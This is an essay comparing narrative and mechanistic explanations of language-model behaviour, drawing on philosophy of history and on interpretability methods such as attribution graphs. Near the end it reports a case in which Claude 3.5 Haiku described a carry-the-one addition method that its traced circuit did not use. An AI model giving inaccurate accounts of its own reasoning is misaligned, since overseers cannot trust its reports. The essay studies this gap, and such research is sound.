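# What Narrative and Mechanistic Explanations of Model Behavior Can Support

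## Three ways to explain what a language model did

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a model gives a surprising answer or behaves badly in a test, people explain it mostly in two styles. A narrative explanation makes the behavior understandable by placing it in a connected sequence of events, often with the model as a character who noticed or wanted something. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts inside the model, what they do, and how they produce the behavior together. Both styles are older than computing, and for much of the twentieth century philosophers of history and of science studied how stories and mechanisms explain things and whether either needs general laws to do so.

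An invented example shows the styles side by side. Suppose a model receives a news report about an official named Ilse Marrow. Her full name appears once, near the top. Several paragraphs later, the text ends with "The committee then thanked Ilse", and the model continues with "Marrow".

One way to explain the output is to cite a regularity. Language models tend to continue a repeated phrase the way it went the first time. This report repeats the start of an earlier phrase, so we would expect the model to continue with "Marrow".

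Another way is to tell a story in which the model saw who the report was about, kept track of her, and wanted the article to stay consistent, so it supplied the right surname.

The mechanistic explanation describes two attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The first head copies some information about each word into the next position, so the position of "Marrow" is marked as coming after "Ilse". When the model processes the later "Ilse", the second head, called an induction head, gives most weight to earlier positions with that mark and raises the probability of the word there.

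All three explanations could be true at once, but each commits the person who offers it to different claims. Understanding those claims requires a little more background on how language models work.

### Inside the model

The program cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the example treats each name as one token), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every position, partly from information that attention heads bring in from earlier positions. The model's activations are the numbers it holds at one layer for one piece of text. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

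Each layer transforms its numbers according to the model's weights, a far larger set of numbers fixed by training. Researchers with a copy of a model can read every weight, but as the cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, "a matrix of numbers doesn't tell us much on its own." So researchers look for larger units. A feature is a pattern in activations that they match to a concept, such as "surname" or "ends in 5". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, formally define it as a direction in the space of possible activations. Single neurons would be simpler units, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

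A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a particular computation. If the whole network is a graph $G = (V, E)$, with neurons as the nodes $V$ and weighted connections as the edges $E$, then a circuit, in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition, is a smaller graph inside it:

$$C = (V_C, E_C), \qquad V_C \subseteq V, \quad E_C \subseteq E.$$

Some researchers draw their findings for a single prompt as an attribution graph, a diagram showing their estimates of which features influenced each other and the output.

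The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the pattern inside the network, from the content, which is what the pattern stands for. A researcher who reports a "surname feature" has found the vehicle by measurement but assigned its content by interpretation, so the label can be wrong even when the measurement is sound.

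The weights themselves come from training. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes pretraining, which typically starts from random weights and adjusts them to improve the model's prediction of tokens across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

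Many models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model will also produce a self-report when asked how it reached an answer or what state it is in. The model generates both token by token, as it does any other text. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes the computation that led to the answer or is confabulation, a plausible account of something that did not happen.

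### Laws and a cracked radiator

The regularity explanation has a well-known formal version. The philosopher Carl Hempel published it in 1942, in an article called "The Function of General Laws in History", and meant it to hold for history as much as for physics. Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History*, wrote against the idea and called it the covering law model, because it explains an event by bringing it under, or "covering" it with, a law. In the symbols that Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, used for it:

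$$
\begin{array}{l}
L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r \\
C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k \\
\hline
E
\end{array}
$$

The $L$s are general laws of the form "whenever an event of one kind occurs, an event of another kind occurs in a specified relation to it." The $C$s are initial conditions, particular facts that held at a certain time and place. $E$ is a sentence stating that the event happened. The line stands for logical deduction, so if everything above it is true, $E$ must be true. Hempel also required that the laws and conditions be reasonably well confirmed by empirical evidence.

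His example was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. Stránský (2020), in *Karl Popper and the Method of Causal Explanation in Historical Sciences*, stresses that the cold alone does not explain the crack. The full explanation starts from roughly these conditions. The car stood outside all night, its radiator was full of plain water with the lid screwed tight, the temperature fell well below freezing and stayed there, and the metal gives way at a certain pressure. The laws are that water at ordinary pressure freezes below 0°C, that it expands as it freezes and presses on whatever confines it by a calculable amount, and that a vessel breaks when the pressure inside exceeds its strength. It follows that the water froze, that it had no room to expand, that the pressure passed the limit of the metal, and that the radiator cracked. The law about expansion is needed to connect the frost to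 the crack. The deduction also depends on the tight lid, since the water might otherwise have pushed its way out.

On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so anyone who knew the laws and the conditions on the evening before could have deduced the damage. Hempel conceded that historians almost never argue so strictly. He thought they usually offer an "explanation sketch", a vague indication of laws and conditions that further research would have to fill in.

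The explanation of "Marrow" by regularity is a sketch of this kind, and it is hard to fill in. "Whenever a phrase recurs, the model completes it as before" is false, because a report might introduce a second Ilse, or an instruction at the top might ask for first names only. If the law says "usually" instead of "whenever", it makes the output likely but no longer implies it. *Explanation in Historiography* (Macdonald and Macdonald, 2008) summarizes Hempel's developed model as also allowing explanations that make the event highly probable. The main objection to Hempel became that human affairs may not follow even probabilistic laws.

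General laws may be easier to find for neural networks than for human affairs, since researchers can train thousands of networks under controlled conditions and look for what holds across all of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training shapes networks. One proposed use of the theory is to identify when the working assumptions of circuit research hold. Such laws would cover networks in general, but they would be far from entailing a detail as specific as one surname in one news report.

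### Parts, activities and organization

Even a law about repeated phrases that had no exceptions would not explain how the network gets from the prompt to the word, because two networks could fit the same law through different internal processes. Mechanistic explanation is meant to describe those processes. Williams and colleagues use a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities "organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon".

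In the Marrow case, the entities are the two attention heads and the activations they read and write. The activities are copying, weighting and raising a probability. The organization matters as much as the parts. The first head has to be in an earlier layer than the second, because the second uses what the first has written. If the two heads were swapped, they would not complete the name.

An explanation of this form tells people where to intervene. If the account is right, a researcher who blanks out the first head leaves the second with no mark to match, and the probability of "Marrow" should drop. If she overwrites the activations at the position of "Marrow" with those from a report about an Ilse Barrow, the model should answer "Barrow", although the prompt still contains the other name. The law about repeated phrases yields neither prediction, because it mentions only prompts and outputs.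 (Hempel's radiator satisfies partly, one suspects, because his laws happen to trace a mechanism. Anyone who has followed the argument knows to drain the water or add antifreeze.)

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that alter it. Observation can suggest a circuit, but showing that the network uses it requires altering the network and getting the predicted result.

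Mechanistic explanations are less final than talk of "opening the black box" suggests. One widely used method for finding features returns more or fewer of them depending on settings the experimenter chooses, and researchers have no principled way to tell which set is the real one. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one. Biologists describe mechanisms in cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and by the same reasoning the best way to divide up a network depends on the purpose, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Limited coverage is a more practical problem. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons. No one has identified circuits for most of what a model does, so people fall back on narrative explanations.

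### What a story claims

Macdonald and Macdonald describe a narrative explanation as one that places an event in a series with a "connecting thread", so that the event looks like a plausible outcome of what came before. They think stories work best for explaining actions taken in pursuit of a goal. Once readers know what a person wanted and believed, and what situation she was in, they can see why she acted as she did. Goals are seldom enough to explain large events. An account of Napoleon's fall should include his appetite for glory, but also disease, supply failures and England's ability to escape the worst of his blockade.

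Stories about models use the same materials and tend to combine different kinds of claim, as in this fuller version of the Marrow story: *The full name was in the report, and the model took it in. Without it, the model would have written some other surname. It wanted the article to be consistent. It had picked that up from all the edited news stories in its pretraining.* Each of the four sentences makes a different kind of claim, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

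The opening sentence describes what happened. A record of the prompt proves that the name was in it, but the claim that the model "took it in" is about activations, which somebody would have to measure.

The next kind of explanation is a counterfactual claim, which is about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Historians can only argue about such claims, because nobody can run the Russian campaign again without the typhus. With a model, a researcher can test one in seconds by running the prompt again without the surname and comparing the probability of "Marrow" in the two runs. Comparing single outputs would be misleading, because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. A large drop in probability shows that the output depended on the surname, but not how the surname affected it.

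The third sentence is a motive claim, about the goal or reason for which the model acted, and the rerun provides almost no evidence for or against it. An induction head would copy the surname whether or not the network had anything that could be called a goal. Testing the claim requires cases in which the motive and its rivals predict different outputs. One test is to replace the two names with nonsense strings in a list of nonsense. If the model completes the pair just as readily, a wish for consistent articles was not needed to explain the original output. Another is to have the report mention halfway down that Ilse Marrow has married and now goes by Pell. Plain copying would still produce "Marrow", but a model aiming for consistency would write "Pell". If the model wrote "Pell", and did the equivalent across many differently built cases, that would give the motive claim some support. How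 much support is disputable, because a more elaborate circuit with no goal in it might do the same.

The last sentence is an origin claim, a claim about what in training produced the behavior. Evidence for it has to come from training: records of the data, copies of the model saved along the way, or a second model trained without the suspected examples. Nothing in the prompt, the output or the finished circuit can establish the claim.

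Statisticians make a similar distinction when they use models to explain data. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) separates statements about one fitted model, about a population, and about causes, each of which needs stronger justification than the one before. The four claims in a story about a language model do not have such a clear order, because a developer might trace a habit to the exact batch of training data and still not know whether any motive lies behind it.

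### From one output to a whole training run

The origin claim also covers far more time than the other three. Completing Ilse's name took a fraction of a second, while the training that made it possible probably took weeks or months. A 2026 taxonomy, *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, classifies explanations in the field by temporal scope, as well as by level of organization, mode of analysis and scope of generalization. It applies the scheme to research on in-context learning and grokking.

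In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. The Marrow completion is about the simplest example, and it can be explained within a single prompt. Grokking happens when a network memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, starts to get new examples right as well. No single output can show this change, which takes place over thousands of updates, so an explanation of grokking has to give a history of how the network changed during training.

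Induction heads involve both time scales. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman et al., 2026) cites research from 2022 showing that these heads form during training alongside a rise in in-context learning. Later research found that in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training, and that a model relies less on induction heads for a task as it memorizes the task in its weights. The two-head explanation of "Marrow" might therefore be correct for a copy of the model saved early in training and wrong for the finished model, even if both produce the same word.

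Biderman and colleagues complain that most circuit research neglects the ultimate cause of the structures it finds, which can mislead researchers. Their example is selectivity, the tendency of some neurons to respond to one category of input. Researchers had treated it as a guide to how networks work, but research from 2023 showed that it was left over from early training and was of little use for understanding a network that performs well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also finds that most interpretability work treats the trained model as static. It credits the recent move toward studying training to models such as Pythia, whose makers released copies saved throughout training and used a public collection of text. Few commercial developers publish anything comparable. Outsiders with access to a commercial model can change a prompt and see how the answer changes, but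 they mostly have to rely on what the company discloses to learn where a habit came from.

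## The dispute over laws and stories in history

Tracing the origin of a model's habit from an incomplete record is similar to a historian's work. Since the 1940s, philosophers of history have argued over how a story about the past can explain anything and what would show such a story to be wrong. Hempel's article gave the argument its modern form. Historians write stories and rarely mention laws, so if explanation requires laws, either historians explain very little or their stories rely on unstated laws.

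Hempel took the second view, which is why he called their explanations sketches. One of his examples was the farmers who moved to California in the 1930s from the Dust Bowl, in the southern Great Plains. A historian might say they left because of the drought and sandstorms. Hempel thought this explanation relied on an unstated law, roughly that populations tend to migrate to regions with better living conditions.

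According to Dray, Hempel gave two reasons why such laws go unstated. Some are too familiar to be worth stating. Karl Popper, who claimed to have published the covering-law model first, gave the example of the division of Poland in 1772. The explanation that Poland could not resist Russia, Prussia and Austria together relies only on the law that a vastly outnumbered army never beats an equally well armed and well led one. Other laws are hard to word precisely without contradicting some of the evidence. Hempel still held that an account with no testable law behind it was a pseudo-explanation.

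Many historians said they understood people in the past by imagining themselves in those people's place. Hempel replied that this might suggest a hypothesis but could not support one. A historian may explain a paranoid ruler's acts from abnormal psychology without being able to imagine being that ruler, or may imagine it vividly and still be mistaken.

### A law that fits only Louis XIV

Dray published his answer in 1957. In the chapter *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, he takes an ordinary historical sentence, "Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies detrimental to French national interests", and imagines a logician trying to find the law in it.

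The logician first suggests that rulers become unpopular when they pursue policies that harm their subjects' interests. The historian rejects this because she meant Louis's particular policies. So the logician rewrites the law to cover rulers who involve their countries in foreign wars, persecute religious minorities and maintain parasitic courts. That is still not true everywhere, because it also mattered that some of the policies failed, that people could see they were the king's own, and that he did nothing to win back public favor. The logician adds each point to the law. When the historian mentions attacks on the Jansenists, a Catholic movement, he writes "a religious body" instead. By the time she cannot reasonably deny the law, Louis may well be its only instance.

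Dray thinks a statement like this is no longer an empirical law, because people test ordinary laws against other cases and this one may have none. The logician has extracted only a commitment to consistency, meaning that the historian would draw the same conclusion if the same circumstances recurred. Her confidence in that commitment comes from her explanation of Louis's unpopularity, so the commitment cannot support the explanation.

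The logician could instead make the law vaguer. But a historian of the Dust Bowl might reject even the statement about populations and living conditions, and the logician would then need a law so general that it rules out almost nothing. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021), a post on a University of Turku blog, adds another objection. If the law is only that people do what they think is best for them, it does not connect the migration to the dryness that was supposed to explain it.

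He could also put "usually" into the law. Dray objects that a law of the form "C is usually followed by E" would fit the facts just as well if E had not followed this time, so it cannot explain why E did. This is Dray's weakest argument. As the Turku post points out, syphilis explains a patient's paresis, a form of paralysis, even though many people with syphilis never develop it.

The post also argues that Dray conceded too much by finding some truth in the one-case law. If a physicist timed a falling rock and then said that the same rock, dropped from the same tower in the same conditions, would always take that long, he would not have explained the fall. Newton's laws do explain it, because they let us calculate the time from the height without measuring it first. Hempel wanted laws like Newton's, so the law tailored to Louis would have failed his standard. Dray's argument against Hempel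 therefore succeeds on a narrower point than Dray sometimes suggests, namely that historians explain things without having useful laws of this kind.

### Reasons, a ladder and a seized engine

If historians do without laws, something else must make their explanations work. Dray describes several things that can.

Dray thinks historians explain an individual's act by showing that it was reasonable from that person's point of view. His example is G. M. Trevelyan's account of 1688, when Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland, leaving William of Orange free to invade England. Trevelyan calls this the greatest mistake of Louis's life. Louis was irritated with his ally James II, but he also calculated that a landing would start a long civil war in England and that he could meanwhile conquer Europe at leisure. Given those beliefs and that aim, the withdrawal was the thing to have done.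 Dray stresses that this is partly a value judgment, which a law about what kings usually do would leave out. The explanation holds even though Louis's beliefs were false, and the reader need not share his aims.

Dray does not require that Louis went through these steps in his head, since someone may see what to do in a flash. There is still a calculation Louis would have gone through if he had had time, or if somebody had asked him afterward to explain his action. Dray adds that a person who wants to understand his own action may have to construct the calculation afterward, as a historian would, and acknowledges that this carries "special dangers".

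The dangers seem to me more serious than he makes them sound.

A calculation reconstructed afterward can show that an act made sense given certain beliefs without showing that those beliefs produced it. Louis might have pulled back out of pique alone, and Trevelyan's paragraph would seem just as plausible. Hempel made a similar objection in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, arguing that we can know an action was rational without knowing why someone took it.

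Some explanations are weaker still and show only how an event could have happened. Dray calls this explaining "how-possibly", and he finds it throughout historical writing. His last chapter, *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, gives the example of a radio announcer at a baseball game who described a long fly ball heading for a spot high on the center-field fence, and then said that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high were baffled, but the fielder had run up a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. The ladder explains how the catch was possible, but not why it had to happen or what the fielder's motives were. Such explanations are legitimate, but a story about how something could have happened is easy to mistake for a story about how it did, because the two read much alike.

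Dray's example of an event that involves no one's reasons is a seized car engine. The mechanic tells him that the cause is a leak in the oil reservoir. An assistant who knows engines may find this a full explanation, but Dray, who says he doesn't know how engines work, does not. A law that engines always seize when their reservoirs leak would not help him, because he could have excellent evidence for it and still have no idea why they seize. He needs the steps between the leak and the seizure. The oil ran out through the hole, so none reached the cylinder. The dry piston rubbed against the cylinder walls and heated them, and the hot metal expanded and locked tight.

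A defender of Hempel can reply that every step is an instance of a law, such as the law that dry metal surfaces heat up when they rub together. Dray is willing to grant this for the sake of argument. He answers that these smaller laws help to explain the seizure only because they describe the stages between the leak and the seizure, and that the law linking the leak directly to the seizure skips those stages and explains nothing to someone who is puzzled. Each step doesn't need a further explanation, because the chain can stop wherever the person asking has no more questions.

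Dray says of this account that "the mechanism has been revealed," and also calls it a "story of what happened" between the leak and the seizure. Both descriptions fit, but they need different evidence. A workshop manual can show that an engine of this design would seize if the oil ran out, but showing that this engine seized that way requires finding the hole in its reservoir and the dry walls of its cylinder.

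The overlap is greatest when everything happens inside one machine. Another Turku post, *Narratives and Causal Explanation*, discusses a harder case, Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition to measure how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Explaining why it took place requires Einstein's theory, a four-year war, Eddington's Quaker pacifism, and an eclipse that lasted minutes. The post quotes the philosopher Adrian Currie, who doubts that such a mixture could be the components of any mechanism. These causes differ greatly in scale, and a story connects them more easily than a diagram would.

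### Knowing the cause without the law

Michael Scriven went further than Dray. *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon's history of the subject, places him among philosophers who trained in England when Wittgenstein's influence was strong there and who studied how people ordinarily talk about explanation, while Hempel's side built formal languages. In Scriven's best-known example, a man reaches for a dictionary, bumps the table with his knee, and tips a bottle of ink onto the carpet. He knows what stained the carpet, though he could not state the laws of elasticity and fluid flow involved, and learning them would hardly make him surer.

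*On the Confirmation of Explanation in History*, a 1980 Cornell dissertation, examines how the man can be so sure. It describes Scriven as holding that people confirm a cause by checking it against a set of possible causes, without confirming any general hypothesis. The stain might have come from the bottle, a leaking pen or a child with a paintbox. If the pen is dry and no child has been in the house, only the bottle is left, and the man also saw it fall.

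Hempel's supporters replied that defending an explanation against doubt requires a law. Hempel held that to call one event the cause of another, and not just say that it came first, is to claim implicitly that some law connects events of those kinds. Patrick Gardiner, whom Dray quotes, observed that when a critic accepts the facts and doubts only the "because", the generalization behind it "comes under fire" and must be defended by appeal to past experience. Leach's *Historical Explanation and Value-Neutrality* defended the covering-law theory against Scriven and others.

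This reply is partly right. If the man blamed a blue stain on a glass of water, his wife would object that water does not leave blue stains, which is a generalization. The list of possible causes also comes from general experience of what stains carpets. But "spilled ink stains carpets" falls far short of the laws Hempel wanted, because it has many exceptions and nobody could deduce this stain from it. Scriven called such statements truisms. His method is weak when the list omits the real cause, because ruling out all but one of the listed causes then makes a wrong answer look well confirmed.

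### What only hindsight can describe

So far the argument had been about causes, but a list of causes is not yet a story. Arthur Danto asked what a historian can say that a perfect witness could not. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including people's thoughts, and writes it all down immediately. In May 1618 the Chronicler could record that Protestants had thrown two governors and a secretary out of a window in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody yet knew there would be a war lasting thirty years.

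Danto called statements like "the Thirty Years War began in 1618" narrative sentences, which "refer to at least two time-separated events" but describe only the earlier one (quoted in Roth, 2017, *Essentially narrative explanations*). Roth's example is that the 40th President of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*. The film came out in 1951, but the sentence became true of that year only when Ronald Reagan took office thirty years later. People in the fourteenth century did not know which disease was killing them, and although they could in principle have identified it, no one could have known when the Black Death began that it had begun.

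Louis Mink was more interested in what a reader has at the end of a story. While reading, she meets the events one at a time, but afterward she can hold them together as parts of a single whole, which Mink called "grasping together". In *Treasure Island*, for example, every episode helps or hinders the hunt for Flint's treasure, and a reader who sees how each one bears on the hunt has understood the book. This understanding does not depend on knowing why the hunt succeeded, because the obstacles are as much a part of the story as the causes of success.

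Hayden White thought the historian creates the whole that the reader grasps. In *Metahistory* (1973) he argued that past events have no plot of their own and that historians shape them into plots such as tragedy, comedy or romance. He also wrote, "We choose our past in the same way that we choose our future." White concluded that narrative history is unavoidably fictional. The philosopher Noël Carroll replied that selecting events or taking a point of view does not make a history untrue. He argued that a history would fail only by comparison with a complete copy of the past seen from no point of view, and that no such copy is possible.

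Roth tries to keep White's insight and still treat history as knowledge. He calls an explanation essentially narrative if nobody can restate it in another form and still explain the same thing. The story of Hempel's cracked radiator does not qualify, because it can easily be restated as laws and conditions. The explanation of a narrative sentence does qualify, he argues, because the thing to be explained exists only under a description that refers to later events. The conclusion of such an explanation cannot be detached from the story that leads to it. Unlike chemists describing a compound, historians have no standard way to specify what makes up a revolution or a famine. Two histories of a period do not combine into one larger history, because they may divide the past into different events.

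Roth is persuasive about description and less so about explanation. *Narratives and Causal Explanation* quotes his statement that "no functional distinction exists between describing that sequence and justifying causal links". The post objects that calling a sequence causal adds nothing if describing it that way is enough to make it causal. In the Reagan example, Roth assumes "for the sake of argument" that acting helped Reagan into politics. The explanation depends on that assumption, which needs its own evidence whatever form the account takes. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, also focuses on causation, arguing that earlier accounts neglected or misidentified what distinguishes narrative explanations.

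### The feeling of having understood

J. David Velleman suspects that stories have a power to satisfy that doesn't depend on causes. *Narrative Explanation* (Velleman, 2003) starts from Aristotle's anecdote about a man who murdered Mitys of Argos and was later killed when a statue of Mitys fell on him. If the fall was an accident, no cause connects the two deaths, yet they make a good story. By contrast, there is hardly any story in two astronomers independently having the same idea many centuries apart.

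Velleman's explanation is that the deaths take the audience through a familiar sequence of emotions. The murder arouses indignation and the falling statue satisfies it. Emotions such as fear and hope are unstable and lead to others, whereas grief and gratification tend to settle, so a story that moves from the first kind to the second feels finished. By the end, the audience has a stable attitude toward everything that happened, and Velleman counts knowing how it feels about the events as a kind of understanding.

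Someone who has sorted out her feelings about a series of events is liable to mistake that for understanding how they came about. She may even find the events more credible. People reasonably prefer an account that explains how things happened to one that does not, but this preference misleads them when the account has only made the ending feel right. Velleman suspects that most readers think "Of course" when the statue falls on that particular man, even though the chance of that happening is tiny.

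He gives examples and asks readers to examine their own reactions, but he offers no experiment. His warning applies even if only some stories work this way, because if a story can satisfy readers for reasons unrelated to its truth, their satisfaction is poor evidence that it is true. He also accepts that plots contain many causes, so a moving history may also be correct. In *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, Siegel separates explaining from understanding in science, arguing that explaining a phenomenon with a model is not enough to understand it.

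### Two books about the Dust Bowl

In 1979 the historian Paul Bonnifield published *The Dust Bowl: Men, Dirt, and Depression*, and another historian, Donald Worster, published *Dust Bowl: The Southern Plains in the 1930s*. William Cronon compared the two books in a 1992 essay, "A Place for Stories", which Stewart (2023), in *Narrative, Place, and Environmental Justice*, calls foundational for environmental history.

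The two authors agree on most of what happened. Farmers had plowed up large areas of grassland for wheat. In the 1930s the rains failed, the wind carried off the soil, and dust storms buried fences and drove many families out. Others stayed, and eventually the rain came back.

Bonnifield tells this as a story of endurance. A natural disaster struck capable people, who held on to their farms and towns and left the country better fed as a result. Worster tells it as a story of failure. In his account, dry years were a normal part of the climate, and the disaster was the predictable result of a commercial culture that treated land as something to use up. Cronon remarks that much of each book's force comes from the direction of its plot, which is upward in Bonnifield's and downward in Worster's.

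The case seems to fit White's view, and Roth's as well. Roth (2020), in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*, holds that evidence constrains historians but can be compatible with competing explanations, and that judging between many histories will depend "less on questions of fact than on framing". Velleman's warning applies to both books, since a reader who finishes Bonnifield's with admiration, or Worster's with dismay, may feel that she now knows what caused the dust.

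But the books also disagree about whether the storms would have come without the plowing, which is a question about causes that no choice of plot can settle. Their disagreement about whether the people who stayed were heroes or had learned nothing is largely about what to admire. A reader can accept Worster's answer about the storms and Bonnifield's about the people, but this is hard to see because each plot presents its causes and its verdict as one thing. Cronon thought there were limits on the stories historians can tell. He held that a history must not contradict known facts, that an environmental history must also make ecological sense, and that other historians will be there to criticize it.

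### How historians check a story

Historians begin with source criticism, which means establishing who made a document, when, for what purpose, and what its author could have known. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant of power to the pope, was a forgery, partly by pointing out that its Latin contained words from a later age. The independence of sources matters as much as their number, because ten newspapers that reprinted the same dispatch count as only one source.

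An independent record is most useful when its makers had no stake in the story. James Malin, a historian of Kansas, collected newspaper reports of dust storms from the second half of the nineteenth century, many of them from before farmers had plowed much of the sod. The editors who printed them could not have been taking sides in a dispute about the 1930s. The reports count against any account in which plowing alone caused the storms, but they don't settle whether plowing made the later storms worse.

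Testimony from the time has an advantage over memoir because the witness cannot yet describe events in terms of what came later, as Danto's narrative sentences do. Caroline Henderson, who farmed in the Oklahoma Panhandle, published letters from the Dust Bowl in 1936, when she did not know whether the rain would return. Someone recalling those years in 1970 knows that it did. If he writes that he stayed because he could see the land would recover, he may be reporting what he thought in 1936 or adding what he learned later. When a memoir contains a description that nobody could have given at the time, a historian can tell that hindsight shaped it. Memoirs also come from people who lasted long enough to write them, and families who gave up and left may have remembered the decade differently.

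Documents written at the time of an event can still mislead, because people write letters to flatter others or excuse themselves, and kings write to ambassadors in order to be believed. In one of Dray's examples, a historian explained the unexpected dissolution of England's Short Parliament in 1640 by the Earl of Strafford, who opposed the dissolution, arriving late at the council meeting where it was decided. If the only evidence for his lateness were a friend's recollection after Strafford's execution, it would be weak, since the friend would have had a strong motive to say he was absent. A note made that day by a clerk with no stake in the matter would be much better evidence.

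Comparing rival stories helps only where they lead to different expectations. If plowing caused the dust storms, counties that had kept their grass should have suffered much less than heavily plowed ones in the same drought. If drought and wind were enough, soil in the grassy counties should have blown away too. Historians can check this against census returns and soil surveys. They cannot check "builders" against "exploiters" this way, because the county records would look the same under either description. Comparing rival stories also partly remedies the weakness in Scriven's method, since a critic with another story is often the one who adds the missing cause to the list.

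Rival accounts of Eddington's expedition could be compared with a physical record. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by 1.74 arcseconds, and a Newtonian calculation gave half that. Eddington announced that the photographs favored Einstein. Later critics argued that he had been biased in deciding which photographs to trust, and defenders answered that he knew the instruments well enough to judge. Neither side could settle the matter by describing his character, but the photographic plates had survived. When astronomers remeasured the disputed ones in 1979, the result was closer to Einstein's figure than to the Newtonian one. This supports Eddington's conclusion but doesn't prove that his reasons for reaching it were good.

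The last check is to ask what would have happened if a turning point had gone the other way. *Narratives and Causal Explanation* reports a proposal by the philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Derek Turner that a historical account can improve in two ways. Thickening it fills gaps in the sequence, and tightening it shows how far the outcome depended on the earlier stages. A detailed account can still be loose if most of its details could have been different without changing the outcome.

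The war affected Eddington's story in an unexpected way by preventing an expedition to Russia that would have measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1914. Einstein did not correct an error in his prediction until 1915, so a successful measurement might have counted against him. Other incidents mattered less than they seem to. Many attempts to communicate between British and German scientists failed during the war, but changing any one of them would have made little difference, because the war would have blocked the next attempt too. The post argues that showing an outcome was hard to avoid explains it just as well as showing that it depended on an accident, so historians who ask what might have been should be ready for either answer.

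Either answer needs evidence about the moment itself. Eddington seems to have learned of Einstein's finished theory from a letter that Willem de Sitter sent from Leiden in 1916. The best evidence that the letter mattered is something Eddington wrote in 1915, which discusses gravitation and Einstein's prediction but takes no account of Einstein's work after 1911.

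## Mental addition, where the model's account contradicts its circuit

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's account of its reasoning with a record of the reasoning itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. When the researchers told the model to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers had traced the computation behind the answer, and it did not match the method the model described.

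### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. Besides attention heads, each layer of a model normally contains a bank of neurons that processes one position in the text at a time. Single neurons are hard to label, so the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate them using features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitated output at layer $\ell$ is

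$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where each matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ records how strongly the features at one layer write to another. Training reduced the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, and also penalized feature activity so that few features would be active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

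The imitation is imperfect. For each prompt the researchers therefore add whatever is missing as "error nodes", which make the outputs match but which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning the weight each attention head gives to each earlier position. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ then reduces to a multiplication:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

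Here $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. These values are the arrows of the attribution graph, and the total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows that reach it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes that matter least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behavior explained by about 20%. The researchers label what remains and group similar features by hand.

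At this stage the graph describes the imitation and is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers push a group of features in Haiku itself to the opposite of its normal value and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph's arrows. They choose the labels and groups before seeing the results, so they cannot adjust them to fit.

Addition makes the labels unusually easy to check. The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Earlier, when they looked only at examples from ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as thinking that a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was for any sum ending in 5.

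### Two paths to 95

One path through the graph estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a second feature, for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The second feature feeds a third, for a sum near 92. The labels are approximate, so 59 can activate features labeled 57 and 60.

The other path works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature that responds to that pair of endings, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The lookup feature then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favor 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

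Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes these two paths. The full graph has a third path of intermediate precision, which the two-path version includes in the estimate.

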